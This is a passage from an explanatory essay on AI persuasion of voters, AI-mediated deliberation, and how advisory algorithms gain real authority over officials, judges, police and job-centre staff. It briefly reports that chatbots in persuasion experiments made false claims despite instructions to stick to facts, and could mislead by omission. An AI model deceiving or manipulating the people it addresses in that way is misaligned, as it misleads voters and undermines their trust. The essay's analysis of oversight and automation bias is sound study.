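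The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. The larger effect was about four times that of advertisements from the 2016 and 2020 campaigns, according to Waldron (2026) in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*. In experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, voters who had opposed a candidate moved by about 10 points. The case closest to a vote on a pipeline is a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that the shift there also reached double digits. People may be easier to persuade on a policy they have seldom thought about than on a candidate they have watched for years.

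Most of the claims were accurate here too, but in all three countries the chatbots that argued for right-leaning candidates made more false claims, despite instructions to stick to the facts. David Rand, a senior researcher on the project, also warned that arguments that use accurate claims "can still mislead by omission", as the lenient pipeline study does.

### AI systems against debaters and canvassers

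These experiments mainly compared AI systems with no message, ordinary text or advertising. In politics, the alternative is often a skilled human. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared frontier models with five groups of human persuaders. Volunteers rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions, had a text conversation with a person or an AI without being told which, and rated the position again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The team's four experiments included 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

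| Human persuaders | Points gained over the control group | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had the advantage of choosing the issues, spending about eight paid hours on research, and competing for prizes of up to £1,000. For the second round, a coaching tool let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Coaching didn't improve their results by a statistically clear margin. No individual human had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

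The AI's lead depended on how much it could write. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to a similar length and speed, its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Typing speed accounts for some of the original gap, because the researchers had disabled pasting to keep AI-generated text out of the human replies. A canvasser with prepared answers might do better than these debaters, as might a friend, a doctor or a speaker in the same room.

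The volunteers were poor judges of accuracy. Their sense that the other party had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to the share of false claims they had read, and they felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

The researchers also measured donations. Eighteen canvassers, from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years, asked volunteers to give the charity some of a £1 bonus. They raised 6.6 pence more per person than the control conversation did, while the AI raised 21.3 pence more. Giving away part of a £1 bonus is a small sacrifice, but a bigger one than moving a slider on a survey.

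### Fading effects and lasting choices

In all these experiments, much of the change wore off. In the 2025 study of 707 issues, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month, and Lin and colleagues found that about a third remained. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their volunteers again. Among the 2,782 people who rated a policy position again five to ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. No effect on donations was detectable after about four and a half months.

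The fading of a persuasive effect matters less for a collective choice than for a private opinion. If the town votes a week after the chats and the council then signs a contract, the pipeline will still be there after the residents have changed their minds back. Researchers have not established whether repeated conversations would make the effect last, but a town system that already texts every household would have many chances to hold them.

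It would also avoid the main obstacle the researchers point to, which is getting people to listen. The British volunteers were paid to take part in a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, and few people would choose to discuss water policy with a chatbot for that long. In a real campaign, voters would also hear from the other side. The measured effects are therefore a better guide to what a conversation can do than to how a referendum would turn out.

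Labeling a message as AI-written does little to protect readers from being persuaded by it. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, AI-written policy messages moved opinion by 9.7 points on average. Messages labeled as AI-written moved opinion about 1 point less than those labeled as human-written, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This isn't a problem if readers were weighing the arguments, since the quality of an argument doesn't depend on who wrote it. But a council couldn't rely on labels to keep its residents on guard.

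Knowing whose side an AI is on seems to matter more than knowing that it is an AI. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct people's economic misconceptions by arguing for the view most academic economists hold. It persuaded them less when they believed it was politically biased. Residents would thus learn more from a label that named the client than from one that named the technology. But in this experiment, suspicion of bias made people less willing to give up a mistaken belief, so anyone could protect a false belief by calling the system biased.

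### An AI that drafts common ground

AI can take part in a public argument without supporting a side. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested the Habermas Machine, a system named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. People in small groups each wrote their opinion on a question. The system drafted several possible group statements, predicted how each member would rank them, and put forward the one with the widest predicted support. Members then criticised the statement, and the system revised it.

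More than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom took part. Participants preferred the machine's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and groups were less divided after the process than before it. The revised statements kept to the majority's position but incorporated criticisms from the minority. The preference was modest and the human mediators were fellow participants, so the result doesn't show that the system would outperform a professional mediator.

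People write first, then see a common text and can object to it, which is a safeguard that a private chat lacks. But the process also changes minds, and the system is designed to win approval. A statement that the town should "secure its water fairly" might please nearly everyone without settling what happens to the laundry. Tessler and colleagues acknowledged that their system doesn't check facts, so a group's shared mistake could end up in a well-written statement. Whoever runs the system also decides what question the group discusses.

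In 2025 Jigsaw, a unit of Google, used language models in Bowling Green, Kentucky, to sort and summarise thousands of residents' ideas for their area. The proposals and votes were still the residents' own. In a paper the same year, *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, some of the Habermas Machine's developers trained models to write the criticisms that particular participants would have written. Such models could help when someone misses a meeting. But if using them became the usual practice, people would no longer have to listen to one another, and listening is a large part of why anyone holds such discussions.

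### Should the system argue for the pipeline?

The case for letting an AI system recommend how residents should vote on a pipeline begins with Mill, who allowed people to reason with and persuade someone they had no right to compel. Residents can still answer back, ask for evidence and vote no. Withholding a recommendation can also mislead them. Suppose the system has found that the reservoir will probably run dry within five years without the pipeline. If it only lists the arguments on each side, residents may conclude that the evidence is evenly balanced. Those who want a recommendation will have to ask someone else, perhaps the firm that hopes to build the pipeline.

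Hackenburg and colleagues add that cheap, skilled advocacy could help small charities and local campaigners compete with richer opponents. An AI that persuades by supplying information might also leave people better informed than the advocacy it replaces, much of which is selective or misleading. Vargiu and Nai are more hopeful, and read the experiments as showing that civility and facts still matter in politics.

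These are good reasons to let the system state and defend a recommendation, but weaker reasons to let it campaign in private chats, where residents would find it much harder to answer back. Checking 37 claims from one short conversation, at five minutes each, would take a resident about three hours. Few people will do that, and the British volunteers couldn't pick out the false claims by intuition.

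Scale adds to the difficulty. A human canvasser who spent 14 minutes with each of the town's 40,000 residents would need more than five years of working days. An AI system could hold all those conversations in one evening, before the opposing side had time to respond. A hydrologist at a public meeting can correct a mistake for everyone there, but has no chance to correct one made in a chat that only one resident has seen.

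Personal targeting makes rebuttal even harder, but so far it seems to add little persuasive power. If that holds, the council would lose almost nothing by giving everyone the same arguments in public, where the pipeline's opponents could answer them. But the experiments tested targeting in short conversations. A system that had adapted to a resident for a year, as Yeung fears, might persuade more effectively.

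The gap in skill also depends partly on design. A system that wrote at human length and speed had no advantage over coached debaters, so the town could set such a limit for any system that takes part in a campaign. The limit would also mean fewer facts per conversation, including true ones. The town could instead give both sides the same system, but that doesn't guarantee an equal contest. In the American election experiment, the two chatbots differed in how far they moved their opponents and in how accurate they were. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that when both sides depend on the same few models, power shifts to the companies that build them, because those companies decide what their systems will argue for, as some already do in their rules on political persuasion.

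The town's system has a further problem that a private campaigner's chatbot doesn't, because it belongs to the council. If a company persuades residents to support a pipeline, residents can still vote out the councillors who agree to a bad contract. But the referendum is supposed to determine what residents permit the council to do, and a council that uses its own system to win the vote is helping to give itself permission. It can avoid this by having the system present its recommendation and evidence to the council in public, and leaving the campaign to residents on either side.

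## Why can advice become binding without any change in the law?

The drought town's council can keep its AI system out of every campaign, hear its recommendations in public, and still end up adopting whatever it recommends. The bylaw that makes the system an adviser wouldn't have to change. Economists have found a similar problem in companies, where the people with the right to decide often don't control what happens.

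### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) attributes the gap between formal and real authority to unequal information. A superior can always overrule a subordinate, but won't if the subordinate knows much more and wants roughly the same things. In companies, for example, shareholders have limited control over directors, top executives may dominate the directors, and those executives often rubber-stamp projects that their own divisions propose.

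Their model fits the drought town if the water officer alone chooses a plan each week. Several plans are possible, and at least one would be a disaster. With probability E, the officer works out the best plan by herself. With probability e, the adviser finds the plan that its own criteria favour. If the officer has found the best plan, she adopts it, whatever the adviser recommends. If she hasn't, she adopts the recommendation, because picking a plan blindly could bring on the disaster. The adviser therefore settles the outcome with probability (1 − E)e, which measures its real authority.

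How much the officer checks depends on what she gains by it. The best plan is worth B to her. The adviser's plan is worth only a share of that on average, a, because its criteria may differ from hers. Aghion and Tirole let the cost of checking rise ever more steeply. A simple cost of that kind is cE²/2, where c measures how hard checking is. Her expected gain is then

EB + (1 − E)eaB − cE²/2

If she raises E slightly, she gains B in some cases where she would have relied on the adviser, and gives up the eaB that relying on it would have brought. The extra effort costs cE. She stops where the gain and the cost are equal, so

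E = (1 − ea)B/c

The table shows this calculation for B/c = 1, the value at which an officer with no adviser would just find the best plan every time. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Adviser finds its plan (e) | Share of the benefit (a) | Officer finds the best plan alone (E) | Adviser settles the outcome, (1 − E)e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.24 |
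| 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.72 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.86 |

A better adviser has more real authority because it has an answer more often and because the officer looks for her own less often. In this example, competence matters much more than shared goals. An adviser that nearly always finds its plan decides what happens in 72% of weeks, even though its plans bring the officer only 80% of the benefit.

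The officer gains from relying on a better adviser, but residents may not, since they live with the plan and don't do the checking. If the product ea rises from 0.2 to 0.4, she cuts her checking from 0.8 to 0.6, and the average value of the plan falls from 84% to 76% of the best. She is still better off because the effort she saves is worth more to her than the value she loses. Residents do better than they did at 0.2 only once ea passes 0.8.

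### Does a better AI get less checking?

In 2020 the economists Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans applied this kind of reasoning to AI. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* draws on their work for the idea that AI quality and human effort may be substitutes. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) also credits them with finding that it can be best to show people only part of an AI's assessment, because people gather less information of their own when the assessment is more precise.

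AI also removes one advantage of leaving subordinates alone. In Aghion and Tirole's theory, subordinates work harder when they expect their superiors not to overrule them, so a company gets more effort in return for its loss of control. A finished water model performs the same whether or not the officer overrules it.

Dell'Acqua tested the effect on 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 applications for a software job and picked out the candidates with strong mathematical ability. Their choices were checked against the candidates' real test scores. Some recruiters got recommendations from an AI that was right about 85% of the time and others from one that was right about 75% of the time, and they knew which they had. Those with the weaker AI spent more time on each application, followed the recommendations less often, and judged more accurately. The difference in accuracy was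 statistically clear when the measure included recruiters' confidence, but not when it counted only right and wrong choices. Both groups did better than recruiters with no AI, so the experiment doesn't show that people should avoid taking advice from AI.

In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and colleagues also found that people made less effort when the AI was confident, but the resulting loss was too small to outweigh the benefit of the AI's information. The model seems right about the direction of the effect, but the size of the effect depends on the type of work.

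### Caseload and blame

In the basic model, one official makes one decision, has no deadline, and cares only about the result. Aghion and Tirole relax some of these assumptions. If the water officer had five such decisions a week and the burden on her depended on her total effort, she would check each one a fifth as much. With the weakest adviser in the table, E would fall from 0.60 to 0.12, and the adviser's real authority would rise from 0.20 to 0.44 even though the adviser was no better. Urgency has a similar effect because a superior with little time investigates only superficially.

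AI can increase a caseload as well as help process it. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of a review agency where AI tools triple the number of applications while better screening halves the error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half. According to the paper, human inspectors also miss a disproportionate share of rare errors, so very accurate output may take more work to verify.

Paying people to stay alert also becomes harder as AI improves. A checker who catches every error raises accuracy by ten percentage points if the system errs in one case in ten, but by only a tenth of a point if it errs in one case in a thousand. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) shows that when pay depends only on observed accuracy, the cost of keeping people checking grows without limit as the AI approaches perfection.

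A council may check less than a single officer would. If nine councillors share the benefit of a good plan equally, each has a reason to leave the work to the others. With the weakest adviser in the table, each councillor would find the best plan about 5% of the time, and at least one of them would find it 34% of the time, compared with 60% for the officer alone. If checking got harder much faster as a person did more of it, nine people who each did a little could find out more than one.

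Officials also care about blame. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a decision-maker who suffers an extra loss only for mistakes made against a recommendation. For example, a judge who thinks jailing a harmless defendant is as bad as releasing one who reoffends will release anyone whose risk of reoffending she puts at 50% or less. If a mistake feels twice as bad to her when she has gone against the algorithm, she will release only defendants whose risk she puts at a third or less when it recommends jail, and anyone up to two thirds when it recommends release. When her estimate falls between those figures, even after she has allowed for the information in the recommendation, she follows the recommendation regardless of what she noticed about the defendant in court.

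Kentucky provides a test of whether recommendations have this effect. According to Plausibly Exogenous' *Algorithmic Help* (2023), a summary of an early version of the research, the state's bail judges saw risk scores without recommendations until June 2011, and then also received a recommendation when the score was below a cut-off. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. Albright thinks the results fit the idea that a recommendation reduces judges' liability for mistakes.

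A judge might follow a recommendation because it suggests that experts consider the score low, rather than from fear of blame. Elections help separate these explanations. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct before trial hardly changed. The information a recommendation gives about a defendant doesn't depend on the election date, so fear of blame better explains the change.

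### Silence, drafts and lost skills

Office routine can change who has to act. A clerk who has waited for the council's approval forty times, and got it every time, may start publishing the quota on Friday unless somebody objects. Aghion and Tirole call this contingent delegation. The subordinate acts without prior approval, and the superior can reverse the action later but does so only when the mistake would cost more than reversing it. Suppose reversing a published quota costs £20,000, because it requires a special meeting and new notices to every household. A council that knows the quota is wasting £15,000 will leave it alone, so its silence doesn't show that it thinks the quota is right.

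The council could also vote on every item and still have little choice. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) argues that a system can acquire real authority by proposing the options and framing the trade-offs, even if managers still give final approval. Writing the first draft has much the same effect. If the system drafts a water code of sixty clauses and the councillors have time to debate only five, their vote also enacts the fifty-five they didn't debate.

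When a system gains real authority, control may pass to people behind it. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) starts from Max Weber's distinction between a formal right to command and the likelihood that people will obey. It argues that an AI agent has no interest in gaining authority, so whoever designs and configures the agent gains control without the formal right to command. An engineer at the supplier may have set the default in clause 31 without ever hearing of the town's laundry. This argument assumes that the agent pursues the goal its designers intended. Lazar, who thinks a system can hold power in its own right, would not trace all of its influence to its designers.

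Officials who rely on a system may lose the ability to work without it. *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness* (Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci, 2024) reports decades of research showing that people who work with automation gradually lose manual skills. This loss, inattention and too much trust in the machine all seem to get worse as the automation improves, and they affect experts as much as novices, often despite rigorous training. The evidence comes mainly from engineering. Zerilli and colleagues found surprisingly little on automation bias in the literature on AI in government.

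In the model, c rises as the officer loses skill. Suppose the water officer has relied on the strongest adviser in the table for years, and checking has become twice as hard for her. An update then makes the system as weak as the one in the first row. Even if she noticed at once, she would find the best plan only 30% of the time, and her plans would average 58% of its value. An officer who had kept her skills would find the best plan 60% of the time, and her plans would average 76% of its value.

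A system can also gain power when other institutions tie their own rules to its output. Suppose the drought system publishes an index from 0 to 100, and the bylaw says it is for information only. The planning office then refuses new water connections whenever the index is above 70. The school closes its pool at 80, and a bank stops lending to market gardens at 90. The bylaw has not changed, but an engineer whose adjustment to the formula moves the index from 69 to 71 now stops a housing project. Kentucky's cut-off had a similar effect, since it added a recommended action to a score that judges were already seeing. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides* describes a recommendation as a mapping from prediction to action.

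### Is it simply sensible delegation?

An official may do best by following a good adviser. From the first row of the table to the last, the water officer's expected gain, after subtracting the effort of checking, rises from 58% to 91% of B. She loses control because the adviser serves her well. If an outsider persuaded her to check more, she would do more work and gain less.

There is evidence for this view too. In the fact-checking experiment, people relied too much on their own judgement and would have been more accurate if they had accepted the AI's confident assessments. The best arrangement let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and left the rest to people. Showing people the AI's assessment in those remaining cases added almost nothing. Agarwal and colleagues ran the experiment with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They estimated that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model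 from 2026, the best arrangement would still leave some cases to people but would barely beat full automation. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that where a system is clearly better than people at a task, an organisation should bar people from interfering with its output.

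This reply is strongest where everyone agrees on what counts as a right answer, as in fact-checking, so that a is close to 1 in the model. The drought town does not agree about the gardens and the laundry, so the officer has to find out how well the system's criteria match the town's. The model assumes that she already knows. In practice, she would learn this by comparing the system's plans with the best plans she had found herself. With the strongest adviser, she finds such a plan in about one week in ten, which gives her about five comparisons a year. If the supplier changed the criteria in March, she might not have enough evidence to notice until the following year.

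### Delegation and drift

Delegation and drift can look the same from outside because the same quota goes out every Friday in either case. They differ in whether anyone chose the arrangement, whether people can see it, and whether they can reverse it.

Aghion and Tirole distinguish a superior who deliberately leaves minor matters to a subordinate from one who rubber-stamps proposals because she hasn't learned enough to judge them. A council does the first if it resolves that the system will set the weekly total in wet months and councillors will decide on any plan that would close a business. With drift, the officer may have a good reason not to check on any given Friday, but nobody decides that she should stop checking. The loss of her skills is too small to matter on any one Friday but builds up over years.

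Even if the council chooses this arrangement, it may not be lawful. In British administrative law, as Zerilli and colleagues explain, an official who holds a discretionary power must consider each decision, and can't pass the power to an outside body unless the legislation allows it. They think uncritical reliance on an algorithm probably breaches these principles. The council could therefore break the law by drifting into such reliance, even though the law hasn't changed.

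Counting how often the council says no isn't enough to show who is in control. Aghion and Tirole suggest such counts as a measure of real authority, but warn that they need correcting, because subordinates don't propose what they expect their superiors to reject. A system trained on the council's past decisions could likewise avoid recommending what the council would reject, so forty adoptions in a row would be as hard to interpret as SKAI's run of agreement with its board.

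*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) sets a useful standard for reversing this, though for research teams. Human approval is substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and override the recommendation or refer it to a higher authority. Otherwise, approval risks becoming a formality. The paper would allow broad delegation of routine, reversible actions and ask for stronger authorisation where an action is costly or hard to undo. By this standard, the drought town's council needs more than the legal power to switch the system off. If the last employee who could calculate a quota by hand has retired, the council will still depend on the system for quotas after voting to take back control.

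## How often do officials follow machine advice, and are they right to overrule it?

From 2014, Poland's job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three "profiles of assistance", and the counsellor who ran the interview could change the result. Counsellors changed 0.58% of profiles, or about one in 170, according to 2015 labour ministry data cited in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska.

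Such a low rate could mean that counsellors had stopped checking, so job centres needed more human control, or that the program was usually right, so they may have needed less. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing how people used the program and what happened when they overruled it.

### Poland's job centres

The program scored each person on 24 items and assigned them a profile, which they could not appeal. Eight items, such as age, sex and length of unemployment, came from existing records, and the counsellor filled in the other sixteen during an interview. About two thirds of people got the second profile, which let them apply for the widest range of help. Around 30% got the third, for those with the poorest prospects, and most job centres had almost nothing to offer them.

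Although counsellors hardly ever overruled the program, 49.3% had done so at least once. Both can be true because caseloads were so large. In 2014 there were 234 unemployed people for every counsellor, so a change rate of 0.58% works out to between one and two changes per counsellor.

Counsellors faced both fear of blame and time pressure, which generally weaken checking. A counsellor who changed a profile had to type a justification and saw an on-screen warning that the system recorded every change. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article on the end of the scheme, reports that staff feared trouble from supervisors if someone later questioned a change. In December 2014 the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds per question.

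The override rate also leaves out much of what the counsellors decided, because they could influence the profile through the answers they chose, without overruling the program. They asked open questions, then picked the nearest answer from a list that the unemployed person never saw. The list of obstacles to finding work had 22 entries, and homelessness wasn't one of them. One counsellor ticked "too much competition" for a homeless person who seemed to lack only an address, and "lack of job search skills and self-presentation" for one who was dirty. Counsellors also had to decide whether someone who would move abroad only for good pay counted as ready to move.

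Practice also differed between job centres. According to AlgorithmWatch, the computer's result was final in many places, while in others it was one part of a wider assessment, and some staff adjusted results to suit the individual. *How Context Matters*, a later study of the same program, attributes staff's ability to oversee it to policy, organisation, professionalism and technology, whereas earlier research had concentrated on the limits of human thinking. If that is right, a ministry can't judge how much control staff have just by checking that they can override the program.

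In an official evaluation, 44% of job centres called the program useless in their daily work and 80% wanted it changed. The state audit office found it ineffective and warned that it could discriminate, since single mothers, people with disabilities and rural residents were more likely to be assigned to the third profile. In 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled that parliament, not the government, should have determined which data the program used. The government then decided to abolish it by December 2019.

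### Spain's police and prisons

When a woman in Spain reports violence by a partner or former partner, police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that it will happen again. The risk score determines her protection, which ranges from an occasional discreet check to an alarm button. Officers can change the score but keep it in about 95% of cases.

That figure is less reliable than its frequent repetition suggests. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) attributes it to officials. It also appears in Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, a summary of an external audit. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* traces it to a 2014 study. All three sources may rely on the same old measurement, and officers may behave differently now.

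The Star also reports that, according to Spain's Interior Ministry, about 8% of women at "negligible" risk and 14% at "low" risk reported further harm. It also cites a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed, in which 55 of the women had a negligible or low score. A low score therefore doesn't guarantee safety, but these figures don't show that officers would have done better by trusting their own judgement, because they leave out the women whose scores officers changed.

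The acceptance rate limits how many mistakes officers can correct. Of 1,000 women with a negligible score, about 80 will report further harm. If officers raised the scores of 5% of the 1,000, they would reach at most 50 of those 80, and only about four if they chose at random. More overrides would therefore help only if officers could tell which women the system had underestimated. The women themselves might know, but Eticas found that only 35% knew their own score, and a woman who doesn't know her score can't tell the officer that it looks too low.

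Prisons in Catalonia have used a tool called RisCanvi for about fifteen years to estimate whether a prisoner will reoffend. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* reports that justice professionals make the final decision and that their assessment matches the algorithm's in "the great majority of the cases", though this is an impression rather than a measured rate. In focus groups held by Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2024) for *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment*, professionals rejected a fully automated system but liked having support for training, consistency and double-checking difficult cases.

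Castillo Ocaranza, one of the researchers behind that study, describes the tool as about as accurate as human experts and more lenient. Two assessors of similar accuracy who read similar files will often agree even if neither defers to the other. When they disagree, their overall accuracy gives no reason to prefer the machine.

Many prisoners involved in violent incidents in Catalan prisons had no current score from the RisCanvi algorithm for staff to follow or overrule. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents had* (2025) reports that 5,785 of the 7,302 prisoners involved in such incidents between 2017 and 2022 had no valid assessment at the time, either because staff had never done one or because it had expired after six months. A figure for how often staff agree with RisCanvi would leave these prisoners out. The Catalan government planned to update the algorithm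 in 2025.

### Kentucky's judges

Judges in Kentucky were less receptive to risk scores. Megan Stevenson's research, summarised in Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, compared detention before and after a 2011 reform that made risk assessment mandatory in bail decisions. Judges released more defendants at first, but the increase had almost disappeared within a few years. They were also more likely to override a low score for a black defendant than a similar score for a white one.

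Albright found that lenient recommendations made Kentucky judges markedly more lenient. This and Stevenson's result can both be true, despite the apparent conflict, because advice can sway close cases without changing the overall pattern much. Albright measured the effect of recommendations in cases near the cut-off, where a judge might have gone either way, while Stevenson looked at release across the whole state, where other things also changed.

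The racial difference complicates the usual hope that human oversight will catch a machine's mistakes. If judges overrule favourable scores mainly for black defendants, their overrides make the system less fair. Anyone who measured oversight by the override rate would count those decisions as evidence that it was working.

### Three Dutch experiments

Field data rarely show what officials would have done without the machine's advice, or with the same advice from a person. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared machine and human advice in an experiment in the Netherlands. Participants acted as board members of a school that had hired three teachers on trial and could keep only two. For each teacher, they saw a short written assessment by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 predicting her performance. Some participants read that an algorithm had produced the scores, others read that consultants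 had, and all read that the scores had proved 95% accurate.

The researchers ensured that the teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written assessment, so a participant who dismissed her was following the score over the assessment. If people have automation bias, more of them should do this when the score comes from an algorithm.

The experiments found no sign that people follow an algorithm more often than human consultants. In the first two, with 1,509 Dutch citizens in early 2020, 11.1% followed the algorithm's score and 10.5% followed the consultants', a difference that could easily be chance. In the third, with 1,345 civil servants in February 2021, 4.8% followed the algorithm and 8.6% followed the consultants.

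The civil servants had a recent reason to distrust algorithms. The Dutch government had resigned the month before over a scandal in which tax officials, relying partly on an algorithm that used nationality, wrongly accused families of benefit fraud. A third of the participants mentioned the case when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. Among the 498 who hadn't known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% followed the consultants, which is not a clear difference.

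The experiments are evidence against the idea that people defer to a computer simply because it is one, but they are weaker evidence of how officials behave in a busy office. Participants made one imaginary decision and saw the contrary evidence beside the score, so the experiments did not test whether people fail to look for such evidence, which is also part of automation bias. Participants also had no caseload, no supervisor and no experience of the algorithm being right. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc note that researchers have found automation bias mostly in aviation and healthcare, where people use reliable systems every day, and they expect that officials could become more deferential with experience.

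The second and third experiments also tested whether people follow advice more often when it fits a stereotype. For some participants, the teacher with the lowest score had a common Moroccan surname instead of a Dutch one. The researchers left participants of migrant descent out of this comparison. The table gives the share of the remaining participants who dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher.

| Participants and source of the score | Dutch surname | Moroccan surname |
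|---|---|---|
| Citizens, both sources together | 8.6% | 12.3% |
| Citizens, algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Citizens, consultants | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Civil servants, both sources together | 8.3% | 5.0% |
| Civil servants, algorithm | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Civil servants, consultants | 10.7% | 7.1% |

Citizens were more willing to act on a low score when the teacher had a Moroccan name. The evidence is thin because the result is statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which the researchers had some reason to use because they had registered their prediction in advance. Nearly all of the gap came from participants who thought consultants had produced the score. Among those who thought an algorithm had, the gap was one percentage point. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that people follow both kinds of advice selectively, since the difference between the two gaps could be chance, but it is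 unclear from these data whether a machine's advice has this effect at all.

The pattern reversed among civil servants, who were less likely to dismiss the teacher with the Moroccan name. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination. The civil servants may also have wanted to look unprejudiced in a survey run by a panel with links to the government. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, or how long the effect lasted.

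American laboratory studies that the same article reviews did find people using algorithms selectively. In Green and Chen's experiments, laypeople followed a risk score more closely when it was high for a black defendant or low for a white one. In a study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants barely changed their predictions in response to an algorithm, even when they learned how accurate it was or could earn money for correct answers.

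### Same rate, opposite results

Nearly nine in ten of the Dutch citizens rejected a score they had read was 95% accurate. Whether they were right to do so depends on how reliable the personnel officer was. You can never tell from an override rate alone whether the overrides were justified.

Suppose the drought town's exemptions system decides 1,000 applications for extra water and gets 60 wrong. Two officers each review all 1,000 decisions and change 50 of them, so both agree with the system 95% of the time. One officer knows the applicants well. She corrects 45 of the wrong decisions and overturns 5 correct ones, which leaves 20 mistakes. The other officer chooses which decisions to change more or less at random. He corrects 3 wrong decisions and overturns 47 correct ones, which leaves 104 mistakes.

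Without an officer, the town would have had 60 mistakes. Both officers agree with the system equally often, but one cuts the mistakes by two thirds and the other nearly doubles them. The agreement rate alone, whether 95% or lower, therefore doesn't prove whether the system or the officers are in control. High agreement would be better evidence that control had drifted to the system if the officers still agreed when someone deliberately included wrong decisions among the cases.

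### The outcomes nobody sees

Judging real overrides this way requires knowing which decisions were right, and public records often can't show that. When a judge jails a defendant before trial, nobody learns whether he would have returned to court if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the outcomes, or "labels", exist only for people whom an official selected for release.

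Ignoring the problem can make a good judge look bad. Suppose 100 defendants have the same high risk score. Forty have a relative in the courtroom who promises to bring them back for their hearing, and only 10% of these would miss it. Of the other sixty, 60% would. The judge notices the relatives, releases the forty and jails the sixty.

The software has no data on relatives, so its records show 100 identical defendants. Only 4 of the 40 the judge released failed to return. An analyst who assumed that the 60 in jail were just as reliable would conclude that the judge had jailed 54 people needlessly, when the true number was 24. A new algorithm trained on these records would repeat the mistake and recommend releasing everyone with that score.

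Eticas cites a study of 410 Catalan prisoners who received temporary release in 2010. Of those whom RisCanvi had rated at medium or high risk of a violent offence, 42.7% did not reoffend. This figure may overstate the tool's rate of false alarms, because the study covers only prisoners whom officials released, and they may have picked the high scorers they had most reason to trust. The data are also old. RisCanvi began to distinguish between types of reoffending in 2016, and Antonio Andrés Pueyo, another of Portela's co-authors, told Euronews (2024) that this change had probably reduced such misclassifications.

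Police protection also makes it hard to check VioGén's scores. A woman with a high score gets closer protection, and if that protection stops an attack, a correct warning looks like a false alarm. In Poland, job centres offered so little to people in the third profile that nobody could learn how many of them a training course would have helped.

Audits can still find specific gaps. Dribia, a Spanish firm with access to the Catalan justice ministry's data for 2015 to 2020, found no serious bias in RisCanvi by age, gender or nationality. But Euronews reports that the tool failed to detect that prisoners under 30 who had been violent in prison were likely to reoffend. A prison officer who knew about the violence could have improved on the score in such cases.

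### The case for letting the algorithm decide

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a 2018 article on bail in New York City by Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues, gets around much of the problem by using differences in leniency among judges who receive similar cases.

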